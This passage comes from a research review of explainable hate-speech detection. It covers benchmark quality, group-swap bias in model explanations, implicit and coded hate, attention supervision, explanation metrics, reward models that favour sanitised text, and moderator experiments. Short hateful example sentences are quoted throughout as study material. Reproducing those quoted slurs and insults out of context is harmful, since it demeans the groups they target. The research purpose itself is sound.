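Even those 11 points may somewhat overstate U-PLEAD's value. The same two language models wrote both U-PLEAD and TARGET, so training on U-PLEAD exposes a model to the style of the test. The lenient practice of scoring only the closest of several trees also helps U-PLEAD.

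The decisions improved much less than the explanations. Gemma's score for choosing the right intent rose only from 46.94% to 50.34%.

TARGET's gold annotations are also unreliable. A domain expert inspected 100 posts from each test and found that the label was correct for 76.25% of them and that the whole tree matched the post for only 69.5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo had tried to make hateful posts harmless in 29.3% of cases, and some posts barely make sense, such as "Of course it's okay! greeting-master is it's definitely ok, in fact, it's great!"

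A model that read every post correctly would therefore still disagree with about three in ten gold trees. That is far too few to explain an exact match of 5.91%, so most of the failures must have other causes.

### Counter speech and false alarms

Every post in Tests 3 and 3b is harmless, because each contains a phrase that rejects the hostile message. On these tests, the mixed training improved Gemma's explanations but made its decisions less accurate. On Test 3, production F1 rose by almost 13 points, but the share of posts that Gemma correctly called "not hateful" fell from 75.81% to 63.18%. On Test 3b, that share fell from 66.77% to 64.37%.

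Calabrese and colleagues explain that U-PLEAD makes a model better at finding slots in unfamiliar contexts, so it marks more of them, and each extra slot makes the model more likely to complete a rule for hate speech. If the model finds the target and the insult but misses the phrase that rejects them, it labels a post that objects to hate as hateful. Gemma trained only to choose an intent did not have this problem on Test 3, where its score rose from 59.37% to 70.59%.

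Prompted models can misclassify counter speech even when they detect that the writer is rejecting the hate. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four Chinese language models on HateCheck and collected a reason for each decision. MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 of the 173 posts in which the writer quotes hate to challenge it. It gave reasons that identified the words as a quotation, but still labelled the posts hateful.

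A slot-filling model with a fixed rule couldn't make this mistake, because a marked negative stance always makes the post "not hateful". Its difficulty is finding the stance.

### The same sentence about a different group

Wang and Song's main experiment changed only the group. HateCheck has 421 sentence templates that exist in identical wording for seven groups, and 325 of them are hateful. For each template, the researchers compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six:

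$$\Delta_g = e_g - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_h$$

Here $e_g$ is 1 if the model misclassifies the sentence about group $g$ and 0 otherwise. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, $\Delta$ is 1 for women and −1/6 for each of the other groups. Averaging $\Delta$ over templates gives each group's excess error.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

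Hy4's stated reasons changed along with its labels. Its explanation for "I really can't stand women like you" described dislike of a specific individual. When the sentence was about trans people instead, the explanation described an aversion to the group, and Hy4 labelled the sentence hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates on which Hy4 missed the sentence about women. The explanation for the sentence about women mentioned gender but cited the absence of dehumanisation or a call for violence, though both were also absent from the sentence about trans people.

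A lack of information about the policy did not cause Hy4's excess error for women. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the excess error fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

The definition did affect results for sentences about immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's excess error for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations cited their absence from the list. Wang and Song count these as errors because HateCheck labels the sentences hateful. But Hy4 was applying the definition it had been given, so the benchmark is at least partly at fault.

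A program found the contrasts by searching the reasons for set phrases, and a stated reason may not be what caused the decision. The experiment does show that changing only the group's name can change the reason a moderator would read. But the sentences are short and artificial, and nobody has run this test on the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Implicit hate and coded words

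Implicit hate poses a different problem because it may contain no openly hostile phrase to mark. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three annotators mark the shortest part of each hateful Persian tweet that justified the label. For implicit hate, this was the metaphor, sarcastic phrase or allusion that carried the hostility. A fine-tuned LLaMA-3 reached a word-level F1 of 58% on explicit hate and 14% on implicit hate.

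When the model failed on explicit hate, it usually found the right area but got the boundaries wrong. On implicit hate, it marked nothing in 80% of the failures and picked the wrong words, typically a name or an emotional word, in another 12%. One tweet says that the Iranian politician Ebrahim Raisi "gives off a sense of killing" when he speaks angrily. The annotators marked that phrase, but the model marked nothing.

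People also find implicit spans harder. Annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on explicit spans and 0.44 on implicit ones, a much smaller drop than the model's. But only 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit, roughly 220 in the whole dataset, so the model had few examples to learn from. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of implicitness from the effect of rarity.

A model can also detect hostility but misidentify its target. One tweet mourns Mahsa Amini, whose death led to mass protests in Iran in 2022, and curses the authorities responsible. The model correctly labeled the tweet hateful but gave gender as the target, apparently because the tweet mentions "this girl".

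Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The “r” in “woman” stands for rights* that this sort of word association is common. They asked nine language models to mark the words behind their decisions about implicit misogyny. The models struggled with or without examples, and mostly relied on associations between words. *HateXScore* found that, on implicit hate, the best open model reliably named the attacked group but quoted words that only partly accounted for its decision.

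Coded words are even harder because their ordinary meaning is harmless. Some French internet users write "Swedes" when they mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. In an example from *ToxiFrench* (2025), GPT-4o-mini explained the sentence "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes" as a comparison of prices. A human moderator who didn't know the code would probably have read it the same way.

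If missing knowledge is the cause, supplying it should help. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B explain implicitly misogynistic posts with and without background text. The text came from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary, or two books on misogyny and anti-feminism. For 100 posts in each language, two of the researchers rated the explanations from 0 (unsupported or invented) to 2 (identifies what the post implies), without knowing which version they were reading.

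| Background text | Italian posts | English posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.35 |
| Wikipedia | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Slang dictionary | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Feminist books | 0.93 | 1.36 |

(Crescenzi and colleagues call this rating faithfulness, but it measures how well the post and the background text support an explanation, not what caused the model's decision.)

Background text helped with the Italian posts, many of which refer to news events and public figures. It made no clear difference to the English posts, which were more explicit. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each source had relevant text for only some of the posts. Even the best Italian average is below 1, the rating for an explanation that captures only part of the meaning.

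The raters also chose explanations with background text more often than those without, by 88 to 18 in Italian and 86 to 27 in English. Part of that lead may be because a post could have up to three explanations with background text but only one without.

Some remaining errors suggest that the model lacks more than knowledge. Without the dictionary, it interpreted a derogatory slang word for women as something women wear. With the dictionary, it recognised the same word in another post, which mocked the idea that a woman could be lonely. The joke relies on the belief, common in the online communities that use the word, that women can always find a partner. The model's explanation missed this belief and was instead about promiscuity, which the word also suggests.

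## Audits of whether an explanation fits the post and the model's decision

When a model marks the wrong words, gold annotations can't show whether it based its decision on the wrong grounds or its explanation misrepresents how it decided. Researchers therefore also audit explanations by altering the post and measuring how the prediction changes, or by asking people to judge the reasons.

### How to read a deletion test

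Comprehensiveness (the drop in confidence without the marked words) and sufficiency (the drop with only those words) can seem to conflict. Suppose a model rates "They are parasites and vermin" as hateful with probability 0.95 and marks only "parasites". Removing that word leaves "vermin", and the probability falls only to 0.92. Comprehensiveness is 0.03, which suggests the word hardly mattered. But "parasites" alone gets 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05, which suggests the word is almost enough by itself. Both scores are low because either insult is enough for the model to rate the post as hateful, so the explanation is incomplete rather than false.

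Sufficiency can also be negative. If "parasites" alone scored 0.97, sufficiency would be −0.02, meaning the rest of the post made the model slightly less confident.

Both scores depend on how many words the explanation may contain, since marking the whole post gives perfect sufficiency. Rehman and colleagues used the five highest-ranked words in their tests on Telugu, Hindi and English. Their Telugu posts average 6.5 words, so five words are most of the post, and their best system's sufficiency of 0.04 is weak evidence of a good explanation. The English posts average 19 words, so a sufficiency of 0.05 is stronger evidence there. The Hindi posts are about as long as the English ones, but sufficiency was 0.48, so the five words left out much of what the decision depended on.

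### Training attention on the words people marked

A language model gives each word in a post a weight, called attention, and researchers often treat the words with the most attention as the model's reasons. In the 2020 HateXplain study, Mathew and colleagues trained models to give more attention to the words annotators had highlighted. With BERT, this slightly improved the labels but made the explanations worse on every measure. With an older type of network, the same training raised word-level agreement with annotators from 0.369 to 0.506.

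In their results, the scores also depend heavily on the method used to extract an explanation. For the same decisions by the trained BERT, LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words and tracks the effect on the prediction, scored 0.500 on comprehensiveness and 0.004 on sufficiency, while attention scored 0.424 and 0.160.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, applied stronger pressure to a smaller part of BERT. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), trains one of the model's many attention heads, the components that each compute their own set of weights. For hateful and offensive posts, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

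$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention on word $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked the word and 0 otherwise. If people marked two words of a four-word post and the head spreads its attention evenly over all four, the average squared error is 0.31. If the head splits its attention equally between the two marked words, the error falls to 0.13. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10.

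*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) used a similar penalty with different target words. Annotators read 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments and marked the words that expressed a moral judgement, such as an accusation of cheating or betrayal. The researchers expected moral categories to carry over between cultures better than lists of insults do.

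The table shows each model's scores without and with training on human-marked words. "Agreement" is word-level F1 against the words people marked. The last three rows cover only the first stage of Rehman and colleagues' method, with MuRIL, a language model for Indian languages.

| Model and data | F1 on labels | Agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
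| BERT, HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues) | 0.674 → 0.687 | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT with SRA, HateXplain | 0.674 → 0.682 | 0.497 → 0.651 | 0.447 → 0.417 | 0.057 → −0.013 |
| BERTimbau with moral words, Portuguese | 0.903 → 0.911 | 0.846 → 0.896 | 0.173 → 0.153 | 0.066 → 0.043 |
| MuRIL, Telugu | 0.859 → 0.873 | 0.558 → 0.575 | 0.685 → 0.724 | 0.095 → 0.075 |
| MuRIL, Hindi | 0.815 → 0.822 | 0.418 → 0.412 | 0.549 → 0.695 | 0.562 → 0.504 |
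| MuRIL, English | 0.814 → 0.839 | 0.393 → 0.474 | 0.753 → 0.837 | 0.087 → 0.080 |

(Eilertsen and colleagues took the "without" figures for BERT from the 2020 study and made their own split of the data, so small differences in that row mean little.)

SRA greatly improved agreement with annotators. Annotators had marked about 94% of the words it highlighted, although it missed roughly two in five of the words they marked. But comprehensiveness didn't rise, so the highlighted words don't seem to influence the decision any more than those highlighted by ordinary BERT. This is probably because the penalty controls only one attention head, so the decision can still depend on different words through the other heads.

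One test post compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. SRA moved the attention to the words of the comparison that annotators had marked. But it still gave "offensive" a probability of 60% and "hate speech", the correct label, only 39%. (Ordinary BERT gave "hate speech" 7%.)

Attending to the right words didn't clearly reduce reliance on group names either. SRA scored 0.714 at separating toxic from normal posts when both mention a group, below ordinary BERT's 0.762. It was better at catching toxic posts that mention groups, scoring 0.835 to BERT's 0.757.

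The Portuguese model from Vargas and colleagues scored lower on comprehensiveness, which by definition means that deleting the highlighted words changed its decision less. Vargas and colleagues instead describe the lower score as a sign of more concise explanations. On a second task, naming the moral category a comment appeals to, comprehensiveness rose from 0.845 to 0.906, so the training doesn't always weaken the link between the highlighted words and the decision.

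Their results also show that a model's highlighted words can agree closely with human annotation even if the model doesn't understand hate speech. A multilingual version of BERT was right on 53% of the comments, barely better than guessing, since half of the dataset is hateful. Without any attention training, its highlighted words still had an agreement score of 0.883 with the human annotation. The Portuguese model, also without attention training, was right on 90% of the comments but had a lower agreement score.

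Rehman and colleagues' results are the best evidence that human-marked words can make explanations more faithful. They tested two language models in three languages, and comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the label score improved in all six cases. Their results may differ from SRA's because of how they extracted the explanations. They ranked words by comparing the model's output for the whole post with its output for fragments of one to three words, instead of using attention weights.

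The published formula for that ranking is puzzling because it gives the most weight to fragments for which the model's output differs most from its output for the full post. If "are parasites" alone made the model as confident as the full post did, the phrase would score near zero. Since the resulting word lists agree to some extent with people's, the program may well measure something else, such as the effect of removing a fragment.

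Their complete system, X-MuTeST, also continues training on the model's own top-ranked words and adds words chosen by Llama-3.1 to the final explanation. It had the highest agreement with annotators in all three languages, including 0.623 on Telugu and 0.513 on English. But Llama-3.1 had no part in the classifier's decision, so the words it adds can make an explanation more convincing without making it more faithful to that decision.

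### HateXScore's four checks

Free-text explanations are harder to test because they mix quotations from the post with claims about it. *HateXScore* scores them with four automatic checks. The first checks whether the explanation states a conclusion, such as "text is hateful". The second masks the words that the explanation quotes and measures how much the model's estimated probability of hate changes. The third checks whether the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups, which by default is a United Nations list. The fourth checks consistency. If the model called the post hateful, the explanation must name a group, and masking the quoted words must change the probability by at least 0.3. The final score is the average of the four.

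Suppose a model gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hateful, and masking the words quoted in the explanation lowers this to 0.30. If the explanation also states its conclusion, names a group and passes the consistency check, it scores (1 + 0.6 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.90. If masking lowers the probability only to 0.85, the explanation fails the consistency check and scores (1 + 0.05 + 1 + 0)/4, or 0.51. An explanation can therefore score about 0.5 even when the words it quotes had almost no effect on the decision.

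Seven models explained their decisions on six datasets, four in English, one in Chinese and one in Korean. GPT-4o had the highest HateXScore on all six, with scores from 0.829 to 0.942. This table shows some of the results on HateCheck and HASOC, two of the English datasets.

| Model | Accuracy of label | Effect of quoted words | Names a group | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HateCheck | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.889 | 0.901 |
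| Mistral-7B, HateCheck | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.807 | 0.551 |
| Gemma-9B, HateCheck | 0.838 | 0.554 | 0.894 | 0.783 |
| Gemma-27B, HateCheck | 0.851 | 0.334 | 0.907 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o, HASOC | 0.562 | 0.850 | 0.527 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-27B, HASOC | 0.646 | 0.295 | 0.551 | 0.639 |

Mistral-7B labelled 85% of the HateCheck sentences correctly, but the words it quoted mostly made little difference to its decision. Gemma-27B did worse than the smaller Gemma-9B on the same check. On HASOC, GPT-4o had the best HateXScore of the seven models but the least accurate labels, so a good HateXScore is no evidence that the decision was right.

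The rules for posts that a model calls harmless seem to contradict each other. The second check reasonably gives these posts a high score when masking the quoted words changes nothing, but the consistency check requires that same score to be below 0.3. The consistency check also requires the explanation to name no group, although the third check awards a full point for naming one. Under these rules, an explanation of such a post can't score above 0.75, and it can reach 0.75 only by naming a protected group.

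The program may not follow the printed rules exactly. On the Korean dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.997 for naming a group and 0.980 for consistency. Under those rules, both scores are possible only if GPT-4o called nearly every post hateful. The results for the separate checks are therefore safer to use than the overall score.

The group check is also lenient because it only requires the explanation to connect a listed group with hateful content, and doesn't compare that group with a gold target. An explanation describing the tweet about Mahsa Amini as an attack on women could pass, even though the writer was cursing the authorities.

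### Agreement between the checks and human judges

*HateXScore* had three people with moderation experience judge 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. They decided whether each one quoted relevant words that influenced the prediction, and whether it named the right group. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.758 on the quotations and 0.731 on the groups. Adding the paper's program as a fourth judge raised these figures slightly, to 0.783 and 0.746.

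So the program agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. But this agreement can't validate the faithfulness part of the check, because the judges saw only the post, the prediction and the explanation. They could judge whether an explanation was plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that people can't judge faithfulness this way.

The score may be more useful for finding errors in datasets. When a model disagreed with the gold label, the judges sided with the model 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time if it scored lower. One post was simply a call to hate a racial group. Annotators had labelled it "non-hateful", but Gemma-9B's explanation of why it was hateful got a perfect score. Well-written explanations may also have influenced the judges, though, since even wrong explanations can persuade people.

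### Context from human annotators

Free-text explanations of implicit hate often miss what a post implies. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving models the implied meaning helps. They used a dataset in which people had written down the stereotype behind each offensive post, and had four language models explain 30,899 posts three times each. The first time, the models saw only the post. The second time, they also saw whether people had found it offensive, and the third time, they also saw the targeted group and the stereotype.

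Crowdworkers ranked the three explanations for each of 200 posts by how faithfully they explained the post. The average rank improved from 2.18 with no context to 1.99 with the label and 1.82 with full context, where 1 is best. The differences are statistically significant but small. For offensive posts, people preferred full context to no context in 60% of comparisons, but the label alone to no context in only 48%. They ranked all three in the expected order 21% of the time, while random ranking without ties would produce that order 17% of the time. The researchers discarded many annotations for poor quality.

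The model is given the verdict and the stereotype and only has to write a justification for them, so these explanations aren't evidence of how a model decides. The experiment shows what a model can explain after people have done the interpretation, which is probably the hardest part.

### Reward models and sanitised explanations

Developers often train and select language models with reward models, programs that score the quality of text. Vecchi and colleagues found that two general-purpose reward models, ArmoRM and URM, tended to give lower scores to the explanations with the most context. ArmoRM scored full context above the label alone in 28% of comparisons, and URM did so in 23%. People preferred full context to the label alone in 59% of comparisons for offensive posts and 52% for the rest.

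The researchers argue that safety training makes reward models score sanitised text higher, even though an accurate explanation of hate speech may have to state an offensive stereotype. In their data, rewards rose with inoffensive wording (a correlation of up to 0.45) and fell with negative sentiment (up to −0.43). These correlations could have other causes, because explanations with more context may also differ in length or include claims the post doesn't support. In a more direct comparison, sanitised explanations got rewards 37% higher on average.

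If that is right, using such a reward model to improve explanations could make them polite but vague. An explanation like "this post contains harmful generalisations about a group" would be safe to print but would help a moderator little more than a generic one.

Vecchi and colleagues' reward model, HARM, reweights ArmoRM's judgements. It ranked full context above the label alone in 79% of comparisons, but it was trained on the assumption that full context is always better for offensive posts. The human rankings show only a weak tendency in that direction. A reward model that always ranked full context higher for offensive posts would differ from the human rankings on about two in five of them, so the 79% doesn't measure agreement with human judgement.

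### Fluent explanations of wrong decisions

*Explain the Flag* tested explanations from a system that combines a language model with lists of derogatory terms. One part looks up terms and has the model check whether the post uses them in a derogatory sense. Another has the model check directly whether the post attacks people for their identity. If both find hate speech, the model merges their explanations into one.

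The annotators who had labelled the test posts rated the explanations from 1 to 5. "Precision" in this table is the share of flagged posts that most annotators considered hateful.

| Language model and language | Precision | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, English | 0.92 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, French | 0.96 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Greek | 0.75 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
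| Llama-based, English | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| Llama-based, French | 0.92 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Llama-based, Greek | 0.82 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

Fluency scores stayed above 4 even where a quarter of the flags were false alarms. The content scores varied more, which the researchers attribute largely to such errors. Annotators complained most often about irrelevant information and wordiness. Explanations of wrong decisions tended to include extra details.

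False alarms can't be the only reason for the low Greek scores, because the Llama-based models had the same precision in Greek as in English but their content score was 0.73 points lower in Greek. The models may write worse explanations in Greek, or the Greek raters may have been stricter.

The ratings also mix whether the verdict is right with whether the explanation reveals the model's grounds for it. Someone who considers a post harmless will probably give a low score to any explanation of why it is hateful, even one that accurately describes why the model flagged it. Such an explanation could be valuable to a moderator because it exposes the model's mistake. Auditors would have to assess the verdict and the explanation separately.

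### A decision built from ten answers

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) derives the decision from the explanation, as PLEAD's models do. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people, threatens harm, or merely quotes someone else. The model answers each question separately and is never asked whether the post is hate speech. A decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no branches learned from labelled posts, then turns the answers into a label.

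The checklist achieved a higher AUC than a direct question to the same model in 37 of 40 comparisons. AUC is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, for instance, AUC on HateXplain was 0.625 for the direct question and 0.802 for the checklist. The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its tree had learned from labelled posts in other datasets, while the direct question involved no training.

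Fine-tuned models were more accurate on data like their training data, but some of them transferred badly to other datasets. After training on HateXplain, the fine-tuned Mistral model averaged an AUC of 0.658 on four other datasets, compared with 0.901 for the checklist. After training on a larger and more varied dataset, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the checklist, at 0.910 compared with 0.897.

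The path through the tree accurately records how ten answers led to a label, but it doesn't establish that the answers are right. For example, one post dismisses women with a vulgar phrase that contains no slur. The model called the phrase an epithet and answered "yes" to the question about slurs. The tree still reached the correct label, but a moderator who read the path would see a false reason at the top.

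The branches also reflect patterns in the data more than the logic of a policy. The questions about dehumanisation, threats and slurs had the most influence, and the question about a protected target had very little. Girón and colleagues consider it redundant, because a post that dehumanises a group must have a group as its target. That holds only if the model counts just protected groups when it answers the other questions. If it decided that "Artists are parasites" dehumanises a group, the tree might classify the post as hateful without checking whether the policy protects artists.

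Even a correct set of answers may not determine the label. The post about women reached a branch where about 60% of the training posts were labeled hateful and the rest were not, although all of them had the same answers along that path. In PLEAD's scheme, by contrast, the same filled slots always lead to the same decision.

When the model refuses to answer a question or uses the wrong format, a program picks "yes" or "no", whichever the model gives the higher probability. This avoids missing answers, but the chosen answer may have little to do with the justification the model wrote.

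The answers on a checklist can therefore still misrepresent the post or the model's decision, as can the slots that PLEAD's models fill in, but smaller questions are easier to audit. A researcher could delete a supposed slur and see whether the answer about slurs changes, or swap the group for another and see whether the answer about dehumanisation stays the same. The AUC scores can't replace these tests because they measure only the final label.

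### Explanations as training data

Errors in explanations can spread to other models if developers train those models on the explanations. HateCOT, a dataset that Nghiem and Daumé III published in 2024, contains more than 52,000 posts with explanations written by GPT-3.5 and curated by people. Training on it improved smaller models' labels on other datasets. Vecchi and colleagues point out that the HateCOT study doesn't test how access to human-written context affects the quality of the explanations.

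SMARTER (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé III, 2025) needs less human work. A language model writes explanations for both the correct and an incorrect label of a post, and further training teaches it to prefer those for the correct label. In a later step, weaker models learn from the explanations of stronger ones. Because the method selects explanations by label, it doesn't directly discourage wrong reasons for a correct label. Training would still favor an explanation that correctly calls "Immigrants are parasites" hateful but wrongly describes it as a threat.

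X-MuTeST's second stage has a similar weakness. It replaces the human-marked words with the model's own top-ranked words, using five for any post of ten words or more, although people marked only three or four on average. If the model has learned to rely on group names, this stage can reinforce that reliance. Rehman and colleagues found that leaving out either stage made the labels less accurate, but label accuracy doesn't measure whether the second stage reinforced the model's own mistakes.

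The same issue applies to the student trained on SPAR-Hate's filtered output, since a filter for format and confidence can let through a confident error about who is under attack. In all these cases, better scores after training show that the explanations were useful on average. To measure how often a student inherits errors, researchers could plant a known one in some training explanations, such as a consistently wrong target for one group, and count how often the student repeats it on new posts.

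## Experiments with moderators and other readers shown explanations

Unlike a model trained on a wrong explanation, a moderator can check the explanation against the post and see whether the marked words really are a threat or a dehumanising comparison. But checking takes time, which explanations are supposed to save. Experiments with readers have therefore measured their speed, their accuracy and how often a wrong explanation changes their minds.

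### Professional moderators at Snapchat

The best evidence on professional moderators comes from a 2024 study at Snapchat. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 of its moderators, all experienced with abusive posts, each judge 2,400 posts from PLEAD. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a generic explanation (the text of the rule) and 800 with a structured one, shown as tagged spans.

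No moderator saw the same post twice. The order of the conditions varied, and each block of 800 posts was used in each condition about a third of the time. In every condition, the screen described the post as reported for being potentially harmful, and the moderator decided whether it broke the policy. The moderators knew they were being timed.

The structured explanations came from PLEAD's gold annotations, not from the 2022 system, whose production F1 was 52.96%. The researchers planted errors in them to imitate a good but imperfect model. Of every 800 posts, 640 were hateful with correct explanations, 80 were hateful with wrong explanations, and 80 were harmless but had tags that made them look like violations.

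To plant the errors, a program proposed spans of a suitable grammatical type, such as a noun phrase for a target, and the researchers edited the results by hand. They wanted the errors to be believable because obvious ones might have led moderators to ignore the explanations altogether. In hateful posts, they removed one span and invented another. One of these posts mentions the writer's boyfriend and insults the people of certain countries, and the wrong explanation gives the boyfriend as the target. In harmless posts, they added a span or deleted the tag for negative stance. One of these posts quotes an insult against women and answers "Shut up", and without the negative stance tag on "Shut up", the explanation presents counter speech as an attack.

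### A saving of 1.34 seconds per post

Some moderators are much faster than others. Without explanations, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. The researchers therefore fitted a model that gives each moderator a personal baseline:

$$t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 \ell + u_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the time spent on a post, $E$ is 1 if the moderator saw an explanation and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the post's length, $u_i$ is moderator $i$'s usual pace and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of the explanation.

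Structured explanations reduced the time per post by 1.34 seconds (±0.32), or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average. Generic explanations changed it by +0.02 seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. At these speeds, 800 posts take about four hours, and structured explanations would save about 18 minutes.

The model assumes that explanations help every moderator equally, which doesn't seem to be true. With structured explanations, 9 of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no significant change and 3 became slower. With generic explanations, 5 became faster and 7 slower. The saving at another company could therefore differ from 1.34 seconds by more than the ±0.32 suggests.

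The order of the conditions also affected the results. All three moderators who slowed down with structured explanations had seen that condition first, and one of them later reported ignoring the explanations. The researchers suspect that everyone needed time to get used to PLEAD's posts, and 48% of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work. If so, whichever condition came first would look slower than it really was.

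This is a bigger problem for the individual results than for the average. A moderator who saw structured explanations last may have been faster with them only because of practice. Across the group, the structured condition came first for nine moderators and each other condition came first for eight, so order would have worked slightly against structured explanations. Two of those nine moderators were still significantly faster with structured explanations.

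### What the unchanged accuracy can show

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with planted errors. This result is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Overall accuracy was unlikely to change much. Nine in ten posts broke the policy, so if wrong tags had changed the decision on one in ten of the harmless posts, overall accuracy would have fallen by only one percentage point. Answering "violation" every time would have been right 90% of the time. Without explanations, the moderators' scores ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%, though some of their "errors" may be disagreements with PLEAD's crowdworkers, whose annotations served as the right answers.

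The 80 hateful posts with wrong explanations can't reveal blind trust either. Their explanations name the wrong target or the wrong attack but still point to a violation, which is the right decision. A moderator who accepted every tag without reading the post would therefore have got all 80 right. That moderator would have misunderstood who attacked whom, but the researchers didn't ask about this.

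Suppose a moderator judges 80% of the remaining 80 posts, the harmless ones, correctly without help. With 80 posts per condition, that moderator's accuracy would have to drop by about 13 points for the change to be statistically significant. Pooling all 25 moderators gives 2,000 decisions per condition and lowers the threshold to about 2.5 points, or somewhat more because many of the decisions concern the same posts. A large effect on professionals is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

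The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. The researchers chose which posts would get wrong explanations, whereas a real model tends to fail on coded words, implied hostility and counter speech. The moderators said that slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context most often made them unsure in their regular work. So a real model would make many of its mistakes on posts where moderators are least able to correct it.

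### Preferences and complaints

After the experiment, 84% of the moderators said they preferred structured explanations, 8% preferred generic ones and 8% had no preference. They also used the two kinds of explanation differently.

| How moderators used the explanations | Generic | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Not at all | 12% | 8% |

This probably explains why generic explanations saved no time, since experienced moderators know the rules already.

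Some moderators complained that the structured explanations were inaccurate, although 80% of the posts had correct ones. Others said they sometimes had to read the whole post anyway to understand the highlighted words in context. They didn't think a better design could save more time, because they would still read the posts. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for complex posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed.

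### GPT-3 explanations for both sides

Free-text explanations carry a different risk, because a language model can generate a fluent argument for either answer. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, using GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, half labelled hateful and half normal. The three original annotators had disagreed on 50 of the 100.

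GPT-3 responded to five prompts about each tweet. Whatever the tweet's label, it explained why the tweet was hateful in response to the first prompt and why it was not in response to the second, so one of the two explanations was always wrong. The next two prompts added "Let's think step-by-step" to get longer reasoning. The fifth was only for the tweet's context.

The 2,400 respondents, recruited through the crowdwork sites Amazon Mechanical Turk and Clickworker, rated how hateful a tweet was on a scale of 1 to 5. There were 100 tweets, eight conditions and three ratings for each combination, which works out to one tweet per person. The table shows the average ratings.

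| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, argues "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short, argues "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Step by step, argues "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, argues "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Short, both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

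Short explanations arguing for the wrong answer raised the ratings of normal tweets by 0.48 and lowered those of hateful tweets by 0.39, and both changes were significant. On normal tweets, these explanations changed ratings about as much as the right ones did. Step-by-step explanations for the wrong answer changed ratings by only 0.09 and 0.15, which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could only support the wrong answer at length with convoluted arguments, and that readers noticed this.

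People found wrong explanations of normal tweets no less persuasive than correct ones. They rated short explanations that wrongly called a normal tweet hateful 3.37 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for those that correctly called it harmless. Many of these tweets contain rude words, which makes it easier to argue that they are hateful. For hateful tweets, the correct explanations were clearly more persuasive, at 3.60 compared with 2.33 for the wrong ones.

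Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets, but this figure is less reliable than the averages. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of its three raters disagreed with the majority of three other people who had seen no explanation. Two such majorities can differ by chance. If 70% of people would call a tweet hateful, two groups of three would reach different majorities about 34% of the time with no explanation. Without a second group that saw no explanations, it isn't possible to say how much of the 20% GPT-3 caused.

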